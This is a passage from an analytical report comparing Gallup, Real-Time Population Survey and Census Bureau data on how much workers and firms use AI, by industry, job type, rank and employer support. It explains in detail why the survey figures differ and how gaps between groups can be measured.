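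| Manufacturing | about 41% | 26% | — | 20% |
| Retail | 33% | 3% | 14% | 10% |

(The federal categories don't match Gallup's exactly. The technology row uses the "information" industry, which includes broadcasters and leaves out many IT firms, and both education rows use the same figure for education as a whole.)

Job type alone cannot explain technology's AI use. Even if every technology employee had a remote-capable job, total use would be only 66%, so job type can explain at most 34 of the 44 points between technology and retail. With Dingel and Neiman's shares of remote-capable jobs, it explains about 20. Job type falls further short for frequent and daily use, since remote-capable jobs would have to make up 174% of technology jobs to account for the industry's frequent use and 200% to account for its daily use.

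Outside technology, job type predicts AI use fairly well. Based on Dingel and Neiman's estimates of the share of jobs that can be done from home, total use would be 58% in finance, 59% in professional services and 37% in retail, each within six percentage points of Gallup's figure.

K-12 education is harder to judge. Dingel and Neiman count 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. On that basis, a remote-capable share of 71% is quite possible. But Gallup relies on employees' own descriptions of their jobs, and by fall 2025 most teachers, aides and bus drivers would probably not have called their jobs remote-capable. If a quarter of K-12 employees did, the formula would predict total use of about 41%, well below the actual 56%. Teachers have to be in the classroom but can write worksheets with AI at home, and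 a measure that classifies whole jobs as either remote-capable or not misses this.

### Tasks and exposure scores

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures AI use task by task, using four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. The sample for comparing occupations included 13,920 employed respondents.

Each respondent typed in a job title, which the economists matched to a detailed occupation. The survey then listed the ten most important tasks for that occupation, according to O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Respondents selected the tasks they performed (4.7 on average) and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who use generative AI for it.

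Adoption of generative AI was highest for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports, at about 61% each. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks, taking biological specimens from patients or telling customers about a menu. 81% of computer programmers and 80% of personal financial advisors used it for their job, compared with 15% of stockers and order fillers and 10% of licensed practical nurses.

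These figures help explain why technology exceeds the average for remote-capable jobs. A programmer and a data entry keyer can both work from home, but only 27% of data entry keyers use generative AI. An industry with many programmers will therefore have higher use than an industry with equally many desk jobs of other kinds. (The survey asks only whether people use generative AI for their job, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with Gallup's.)

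Before such data existed, researchers relied on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with but don't measure whether anyone uses it. One widely used set, by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity at it. The set has three versions, each assuming more capable AI than the last.

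Bick and colleagues compared six scores with actual adoption. A score that explained 100% of the variation would predict every occupation's adoption rate exactly.

| Exposure score | Variation across occupations explained |
|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), broadest version | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, middle version | 40% |
| Webb (2020) | 23% |
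| Eloundou and colleagues, narrowest version | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.6% |

The economists give the range as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the last row. The 2018 score concerns machine learning in general, so it is not very surprising that it fails to predict chatbot use.

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six exceeded 70%, and no task did. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in who uses generative AI, so use varies a great deal among people in very similar jobs.

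Jobs may still matter a lot for the industry gaps despite that low percentage. Suppose half of all workers had jobs in which 70% of people used AI, and the other half had jobs in which 20% did. Job type would explain only about 25% of the variation among individuals, despite the 50-point gap between the two groups. Individual differences mostly cancel out in an industry's average, unless keen users are concentrated in particular industries.

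Industries may differ in AI use partly because people learn from using it. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. Bick and colleagues also estimated that a 10-point rise in AI use across a worker's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. The estimate assumes that, within a broad occupation group, AI enthusiasts don't choose jobs with tasks suited to AI. If the estimate is right, a programmer who starts by using AI for code may go on to use it for emails and planning, which would widen the technology industry's lead beyond what its coding tasks explain.

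### Clerical workers

Clerical workers are the largest exception to the exposure scores, and they work in every industry. The next table compares their use of generative AI with the use that the broadest version of Eloundou and colleagues' score predicts.

| Occupation | Actual use | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% | 61% |
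| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% | 56% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34% | 61% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have limited technology skills or little incentive to try AI, and that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may limit their use of it. Tellers and claims clerks presumably lower the figures for finance, as medical secretaries do for health care.

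Some occupations used AI far more than predicted, including special education teachers (71%, against a predicted 39%) and chief executives (80%, against 52%). Bick and colleagues note that these workers tend to have more autonomy. The figure for construction equipment operators (61%, against 20%) looks less reliable. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate from a group that small could easily be off by 20 points.

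Clerical workers' prospects are hard to predict because they are highly exposed to AI but use it little. O'Brien and Sanders cited research by Sam Manning, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which identified 6.1 million US workers who are heavily exposed to AI and less equipped to adapt. The original working paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), reports the same figure, which is 4.2% of the workforce studied.

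Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations on adaptive capacity, or how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score gives equal weight to workers' savings net of unsecured debt, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, the density of the labor markets where they live, and the share aged 55 or over. The 6.1 million are the people employed in occupations in the top quarter for AI exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The count is by occupation, so it includes secretaries with large savings and leaves out workers with no savings in other occupations.

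Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity.

Ten of the exposed occupations on the paper's list add up to the 6.1 million. The largest are general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000). Receptionists, who use AI little, aren't among the ten because their adaptive capacity is slightly above the cutoff.

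The total is sensitive to that cutoff. Office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents, 3.8 million people in all, are within three percentile points of it. In the version published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Manning and Aguirre cover 300 occupations and count only 3.3 million workers, or 2.5%. The AP quoted the working paper correctly, but "several million" would be a safer estimate than 6.1 million.

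O'Brien and Sanders also report that about 86% of these workers are women, a figure from the companion report by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. College towns and state capitals have the highest shares of these workers, but Manning and Aguirre found shares between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The largest numbers live in big cities, so the AP's description of the group as concentrated in smaller cities needs some qualification.

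A different exposure score could also change the count. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index that shifts exposure toward legal, financial and analytical occupations. Under this index, 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 4.7% under a benchmark index. Proportionally, most of that shift comes from calibrating the index to observed use of Anthropic's Claude, whose users tend to have high-wage knowledge jobs.

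Manning and Aguirre stress that none of these counts predicts layoffs. But low AI use doesn't mean clerical workers' jobs are safe, since an employer could install software that answers the phone even if the receptionist never uses AI.

### Leaders, managers and individual contributors

In fall 2025, 69% of leaders used AI at work, compared with 55% of managers and 40% of individual contributors, who manage no one. Frequent use was 44% among leaders, 30% among managers and 23% among individual contributors. Gallup reported that these shares had risen to 51%, 36% and 26% by Q2 2026. Leaders were then 25 points ahead of individual contributors in frequent use, up from 8 points in 2023.

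Rank alone can't explain the highest and lowest rates of AI use among the industries. Retail's 33% is below the rate for individual contributors, and technology's 77% is above the rate for leaders, so no mix of ranks would produce either figure. The mix also has little effect on an industry's average. An industry with 10 more leaders and 10 fewer individual contributors per 100 employees than another would have a total rate only about 3 points higher.

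Part of the difference between ranks probably comes from job type, because leaders more often hold office-based, remote-capable jobs, as Kemp points out. But job type doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Even if every leader had a remote-capable job, the formula would give them a total use of 66%, slightly below the actual 69%, and some leaders run factories or hospitals and can't work remotely. Autonomy may also contribute, since leaders can usually try a new tool without asking anyone.

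Better access to AI doesn't explain leaders' higher use either. Kemp found in February 2026 that among employees of organizations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders, 52% of managers and 46% of individual contributors were frequent users. The 21-point gap between leaders and individual contributors matches the gap among all employees the previous fall.

### Employers and manager support

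Organizational adoption is the share of employees who say their employer has integrated AI tools. In fall 2025, 38% said it had, 41% said it had not and 21% didn't know. The share saying yes rose from 41% in Q1 2026 to 47% in Q2, according to Kemp, and reached 49% in August. The August figure is a share of employees, so a company with 100,000 workers counts far more than one with ten, although Gallup at one point describes it as a share of US organizations.

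Comparisons with earlier surveys are also misleading because Gallup added a "don't know" option between May and August 2025. The share of employees who said their organization had implemented AI fell from 44% to 37% between those surveys because people who would previously have guessed could now say they didn't know. Kemp found that 26% of individual contributors, 16% of managers and 7% of leaders didn't know in August.

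Unlike job type and rank, organizational adoption could in principle produce the whole range of industry figures. Makridis found that in private organizations that had adopted AI, 94% of employees were total users where managers actively supported AI, and 76% where support was low. In the public sector, the shares were 88% and 78%. Suppose that 80% of all employees who reported adoption used AI. These users would account for about 30 of the 46 percentage points of national total use, so about 25% of employees who did not report adoption would also have used AI. At these rates, total use would be 77% in technology if about 95% of its employees reported adoption, and 33% in retail if about 15% did.

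Gallup's articles on the fall wave don't give organizational adoption by industry, so these shares remain hypothetical. It is also uncertain whether adoption leads to use or the reverse. A software company buys coding assistants because it employs programmers who will use them, and people who use their employer's AI tools are more likely to know that it has adopted AI.

In organizations that offer AI, use also varies with how employees describe their workplace. The table shows the share of frequent users in February 2026.

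| Statement about the workplace | Strongly agree | Do not strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with existing systems and processes | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports AI use | 78% | 44% |
| The organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| The organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of widespread adoption, but the survey shows a strong association, not causation. Employees who are keen on AI may ask their managers for support and get it, or may notice it more. Managers also have more reason to encourage AI when their team benefits from it than when their team does work such as stocking shelves. Some of the 34-point difference must therefore come from the employees and their jobs rather than from manager support.

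Manager support would explain only part of the industry gaps, even if it caused the entire difference in frequent AI use between employees who strongly agree that their manager supports using AI and those who don't. In May 2026, 36% of employees in organizations with AI strongly agreed. If every employer in two industries offered AI, and half of employees strongly agreed in one industry and a quarter in the other, frequent use would differ by about 9 points. The gap between technology and retail is 38 points.

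Makridis's sector figures also suggest that the effect of manager support differs between private and public organizations. In the fall wave, 80% of private employees with high support used AI frequently, compared with 44% of those with low support. In public organizations, the figures were 65% and 37%. Public employees used AI less often than private ones even where managers supported it, and they were less likely to say that their organization had a clear AI strategy (37% against 53%).

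The best evidence that employers matter comes from an international comparison that takes job differences into account. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption is closely linked to firms' management practices and to whether they actively encourage workers to use AI. According to the Harvard economist Raffaella Sadun's summary of the results, *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (2025), 43% of workers in the United States used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% in six European countries. Demographics, occupation, firm size and industry accounted for 55% of that gap, and employer encouragement accounted for 80% of the rest.

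Who the workers are and where they work account for about 6 of the 11 points, and encouragement accounts for 4. The comparison is between countries, so the proportions may be quite different for American industries. Workers who like AI may also seek out employers who encourage it.

### Explanations the published tables can't separate

Gallup's articles report AI use by industry, job type, rank and employer support, but mostly one at a time. A technology executive with a remote-capable job at a company that has adopted AI counts toward the high-use group in each breakdown. The differences therefore overlap, and adding them would count the same people several times.

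The effects of job type and organizational adoption are especially hard to separate. Suppose, as before, that 80% of employees who report adoption use AI and 25% of others do, whatever their job. If 75% of people in remote-capable jobs and 13% of people in other jobs reported adoption, total use would be 66% and 32%, matching Gallup's figures, and overall adoption would be 38%. Job type would have no effect of its own on AI use. The published figures fit this explanation as well as one in which desk work leads people to use AI and employers adopt it in response.

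The effects of rank and job type are hard to separate because leaders tend to have desk jobs. The same is true of manager support and enthusiasm, since either can lead to the other. Differences in tasks are a likely reason job type matters, but Gallup's tables don't show which tasks people in each industry perform.

A table of AI use by job type within each industry, split again by organizational adoption, would help separate the effects of job type and adoption. Gallup has the data to build one, though some of the groups would be small. If 14% of 1,500 retail respondents had remote-capable jobs, there would be about 210 of them, and the margin of error on their AI use would be around 10 points even before the split by adoption. Combining four waves could cut the margin to about 5 points, though it would be somewhat larger if many of the same people answered each time.

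## Whether later waves and other surveys show the same gaps

Gallup surveyed employees three more times between fall 2025 and August 2026, and AI use at work was higher in each wave.

| Wave | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| October–November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
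| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Over the whole period, total use grew by about a third and daily use doubled, so daily users rose from 20% to 30% of all users. Total use was flat in fall 2025 but had risen four points by February, and Kemp noted that it had reached half of employees for the first time.

### Daily use by industry in August 2026

The table compares Gallup's August 2026 figures with those from the previous fall.

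| Industry | Daily users, October–November 2025 | Daily users, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 31% | 44% |
| Finance | — | 29% |
| Professional services | 16% | 24% |
| Health care | 13% | 8% to 17% |
| Retail | 10% | 8% to 17% |
| The five other industries | — | 8% to 17% |
| All employees | 12% | 16% |

No industry below professional services came within seven percentage points of it. The eight-point rise in professional services is about twice its likely margin of error, assuming 1,500 respondents in each wave.

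Technology had the largest known rise in daily use, but it is a small industry. If it employs about 6% of workers, as James and Pendell's figures suggest, it accounted for only about a fifth of the national increase since the fall.

### Whether the gaps widened

In the fall 2025 release, Kemp wrote that the gains in finance and professional services had widened the gaps with industries where AI use was lower. Finance's lead over retail in total use grew from 25 points in August 2025 to 31 in the fall. But that six-point change combines the sampling errors of four estimates, and its margin of error would be about seven points if each industry had 1,500 respondents in each wave. Over the same quarter, finance went from 18 points behind technology to 13.

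For technology and retail, the answer depends on the threshold.

| Technology's lead over retail | August 2025 | October–November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total users | 43 points | 44 points | — |
| Frequent users | 32 points | 38 points | — |
| Daily users | — | 21 points | 27 to 36 points |

Technology's lead over retail in total use hardly changed between the fall and August, while its lead in daily use grew by at least six percentage points for any retail figure within Gallup's range. The change in the ratio is less clear, because daily use in technology was 3.1 times retail's rate in the fall and between 2.6 and 5.5 times in August. If daily use in retail rose from 10% to 17%, it grew proportionally faster than in technology, even though the gap in percentage points widened.

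The third measure is the odds ratio, which is one group's odds of using AI divided by another's. A group's odds are the share who use AI divided by the share who don't, so an industry where 75% use AI has odds of 3. The next table shows all three measures for Gallup's longer series, which began in Q2 2023.

| Comparison | Q2 2023 | Q4 2025 | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
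| Remote-capable and other jobs, total users | 28% and 15% | 66% and 32% | 13 → 34 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 2.2 → 4.1 |
| Remote-capable and other jobs, frequent users | 13% and 8% | 40% and 17% | 5 → 23 | 1.6 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 3.3 |
| Leaders and individual contributors, frequent users | 17% and 9% | 44% and 23% | 8 → 21 | 1.9 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 2.6 |

The gap between remote-capable and other jobs widened on every measure. Whether the gap between leaders and individual contributors widened depends on the measure used. Kemp says it has widened over time, which is true in percentage points, but leaders were 1.9 times as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in both years. Frequent use grew about 2.6-fold in both groups.

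Ratios also have a weakness, because their size depends on whether one counts the people who use AI or those who don't. The ratio for total use in the first row rose only from 1.9 to 2.1, while non-use (here, anything below a few times a year) went from 1.2 times as common in other jobs as in remote-capable ones to twice as common. The odds ratio has the same size whichever group one counts.

### Percentages near a ceiling

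The 100% ceiling affects comparisons of growth between industries well before any industry reaches it. Total use in technology was 77% in fall 2025, so it could rise by at most 23 points, to 1.3 times that level. Retail, at 33%, could rise by as much as 67 points, which would triple its share.

Suppose the odds of using AI double every year in two industries, and one is always two years behind the other.

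| Year | Leading industry | Following industry | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% | 14 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 30 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 33 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 94% | 80% | 14 | 1.2 |

The gap in percentage points more than doubles and then shrinks back to its starting size, while the ratio falls throughout. Yet the second industry stays two years behind the first, and the odds ratio is 4 in every row.

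In total use, technology and retail look like the middle rows of this table, where the gap in points is near its peak and barely changes. In daily use, they are closer to the top rows, where the gap grows quickly. The same underlying lag could therefore produce both a flat gap in total use and a widening gap in daily use, and neither by itself shows that retail is falling further behind.

Using odds also changes the result within the fall 2025 wave. Technology's lead over retail is larger for daily use than for total use when measured as a ratio of percentages, but smaller when measured as an odds ratio (4.0 for daily use against 6.8 for total use).

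The odds ratio is also flawed, because it assumes every industry could reach 100% use, which may be wrong for retail. If a third of retail jobs have no use for AI, retail can reach only about 67%. Its 33% is then half of what it can reach, and the odds ratio makes it look further behind than it is.

### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

All of this evidence comes from one company's panel. Two other national surveys cover AI use by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, compares them.

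The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks someone at each firm whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. About 10% to 11% answer that they do not know. The Bureau splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and contacts one group every two weeks, so it contacts each firm every 12 weeks. In late 2025 about 20,000 firms answered per round, roughly a tenth of those contacted. Because each round reaches different firms, Allen averages four rounds at a time.

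Until fall 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services." In November 2025, it changed the question to cover any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements should have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. The old wording was meant to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

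The old series ended with nearly 10% of firms using AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, reports a rate of 17.3% in November under the new question. Most of the jump comes from the change in wording, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that AI use nearly doubled within about two months.

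The change also affected some industries much more than others. Allen puts the jump at 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing, which implies that professional services went from about 23% to 33% and manufacturing from about 5% to 12%. A law firm mostly produces documents, so its use of AI for writing probably counted under either question, while a factory that used AI only in its sales office would have counted only under the new one. The new question widened the gap between the two industries from 18 points to 21 and lowered the ratio from 4.8 to 2.7, so neither shift is evidence that firms changed how they used AI.

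AI use has risen since then, with the new question wording unchanged. In the round ending on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of firms used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share at 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted averages of the six most recent rounds as of the Bureau's release on 22 October:

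| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |

The U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, though use rose among larger firms.

### The Real-Time Population Survey of workers

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), the source of the time-savings estimates for finance, polls workers instead of firms. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people have answered its questions on generative AI each quarter since August 2024. They first read a definition of generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those with a job then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

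That question has no time period or minimum frequency, so someone who tried a chatbot twice in the spring has to decide whether this counts. Gallup's scale would put the same person at "a few times a year". Unlike Gallup's survey, the RPS excludes other kinds of AI.

Despite these differences, the two surveys show similar national trends. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows the share of workers using generative AI rising from 35.1% in Q2 2025 to 45.2% in Q2 2026. Gallup's total rose from 40% to 52%. The RPS figure was five to eight points lower than Gallup's in every quarter of that period, but the growth was about the same.

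The surveys are closer still on daily use. In the November 2025 RPS, about 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, the same share as reported daily use in Gallup's fall wave. Allen compares the RPS figure with Gallup's 8% from mid-2025, which makes the surveys look further apart than they were.

### How 18% of firms and 41% of workers can both be right

At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI according to the BTOS, and 41% of workers did according to the RPS. These figures are compatible, mainly because most firms are small but most people work for large ones.

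Suppose nine firms have 5 employees each and a tenth has 100. If only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI but 34% of workers do (50 of 145).

According to Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly measures small businesses, while a survey of workers mostly reaches people at large ones, where AI use is higher.

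*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses extra questions that the Bureau added to the BTOS from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Weighting by employment therefore closes 14 points of the 23-point gap between the two surveys.

Some workers use AI at firms that don't count themselves as users, which can explain more of the difference. The paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and that workers sometimes use AI for tasks when their firm hasn't formally adopted it.

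The firms where workers used AI employed 41% of all workers. This matches the RPS figure partly by coincidence. Most of those firms surely have some employees who don't use AI, so the share of workers who do should be well below 41%. If the RPS is right, the people who answer for their firms must be overlooking a good deal of AI use.

The same problem is more obvious in a third survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asked 1,032 business executives about AI in November 2025. When responses were weighted by employment, 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI and 54% was at firms that used language models. Allen reasonably treats such figures as an upper bound on workers' access to AI, and suggests that differences in firm size account for a considerable share of the gap with the BTOS.

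Firm size can't explain most of the difference, though. Without employment weights, 69% of the firms in the executives' survey used AI, while the BTOS found a rate of only 37% even among firms with 250 or more employees in spring 2026. The questions probably matter more. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a list helps people remember things that a single yes-or-no question misses. Allen also mentions that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms familiar with the old BTOS wording may still think the question is about substantial use.

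The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports, based on payment records, that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The records come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, and its customers are probably quicker to buy new software than the average firm.

### Surveys of workers that disagree

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, tracks three surveys of generative AI or AI use at work. Gallup's survey and the RPS show use at work still growing toward 50%, while the survey by the economists Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues shows it falling.

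The Stanford researchers point out that such surveys differ in sample size, in the population they represent and in how they ask the question. A single decline can also be temporary, as when the RPS dropped from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024 before its long rise. Gallup's samples are about four times as large as those of the RPS, and its total has not fallen in any wave since Q2 2025, so growth is the better-supported conclusion, although the increases in these two surveys don't explain why the third one fell.

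Hartley and colleagues' results are similar to those of the other surveys on how regularly people use AI. In December 2025, 33% of the workers in their survey who used generative AI did so daily, as Allen reports. The corresponding shares are 29% in the RPS and 26% in Gallup's fall wave.

The American Job Quality Study, released in October 2026, found less AI use than the latest wave of Gallup's Workforce survey. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. In Gallup's August wave, 32% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, a stricter threshold, and 47% used it less than a few times a year.

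Gallup ran the study with Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund, so the difference is not between rival pollsters. The results are similar to Gallup's own from the previous fall and winter, when 26% to 28% of employees were frequent users and 50% to 54% fell below the threshold for total use. If the interviews took place well before the release, timing may explain most of the difference.

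In a survey by Ipsos and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, three in ten workers used AI at least weekly, which falls between the two. The RPS estimate is higher, at 35% in November 2025, but it counts anyone who used generative AI at least once in the previous week.

### The order of industries

The surveys agree much better on which industries use AI most. The table puts Gallup's fall 2025 figures beside the other two surveys.

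| Industry | Gallup, total users | RPS, workers using generative AI | BTOS, firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or information | 77% | 70% | 37% |
| Finance | 64% | 63% | 30% |
| Professional services | 62% | 62% | 33% |
| Real estate | — | 58% | 24% |
| Wholesale trade | — | 48% | 13% |
| Manufacturing | about 41% | 40% | about 12% |
| Health care | 41% | — | 18% |
| Retail | 33% | 32% | about 14% |
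| Hotels and restaurants | — | 21% | 8% |
| All | 46% | 41% | 18% |

(The RPS figures are from November 2025. Most of the BTOS figures are averages for the end of 2025, but the one for health care is from a single round in November and the one for retail is from May 2026. The RPS and BTOS figures in the first row are for "information".)

Technology or information ranks first in all three surveys, followed by finance and professional services, with retail far below. The two surveys of workers, Gallup and the RPS, are within about a point of each other in the four industries they both cover besides technology. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the surveys ask different questions and their national figures are five points apart.

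The RPS also shows that retail is not the bottom of the economy. Hotels and restaurants were 11 points lower.

The lower-ranked industries are in a different order for firms than for workers. Manufacturing is ahead of retail among workers, but not among firms. The share of manufacturing workers who used AI was about 3.3 times the share of manufacturing firms that did, compared with 1.9 times in professional services. A few large manufacturers probably employ many of the industry's AI users, while thousands of small workshops that don't use AI lower the share of firms that do.

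Health care workers were below the national figure in Gallup's survey, but health care firms were slightly above the average for all firms in November 2025 and three points above it by early October 2026 (27.6% against 24.6%), according to Kent Applied. Many health care firms are doctors' and dentists' practices. A whole practice counts as a user if one doctor has an AI scribe, and a hospital with thousands of aides and cleaners counts as only one firm. Allen adds that federal statistics put drug makers under manufacturing and life sciences research under professional services, which takes some likely AI users out of health care.

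### Growth by industry in the RPS

The RPS is less reliable for changes within one industry because each quarter's sample is small. Allen found that AI use at work grew fastest in manufacturing in the year to November 2025, by 14.5 points or 58%, but the starting point was unusually low. In Bick and colleagues' manufacturing series, use was 35% in Q3 2024, 25% in Q4 2024 and 32% in Q1 2025. Use rose by only six points in the year to Q3 2025.

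Averaging several quarters removes some of this noise.

| Industry | Average, Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Average, Q3 2025 to Q1 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 60% | 69% | +9 |
| Manufacturing | 32% | 43% | +11 |
| Retail | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| All workers | 33% | 41% | +7 |

Manufacturing still grew faster than the workforce as a whole, though by much less than the 58% suggests. Professional services may have overtaken it since. Bick and colleagues estimate that use there rose from 52% in Q2 2025 to 70% a year later, although ten of those 17 points came in a single quarter.

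AI use in retail hardly grew. If a tenth of respondents work in the industry, the margin of error on its change would be about four points, so retail probably fell behind the seven-point rise for all workers. By itself, Gallup's flat total for retail in fall 2025 could have been due to chance, but Bick and colleagues found the same lack of growth over a longer period and with different respondents. AI use in the information industry rose in their data, so the gap between the two industries widened from about 30 points to 38, and the odds ratio rose from 3.5 to 5.0.
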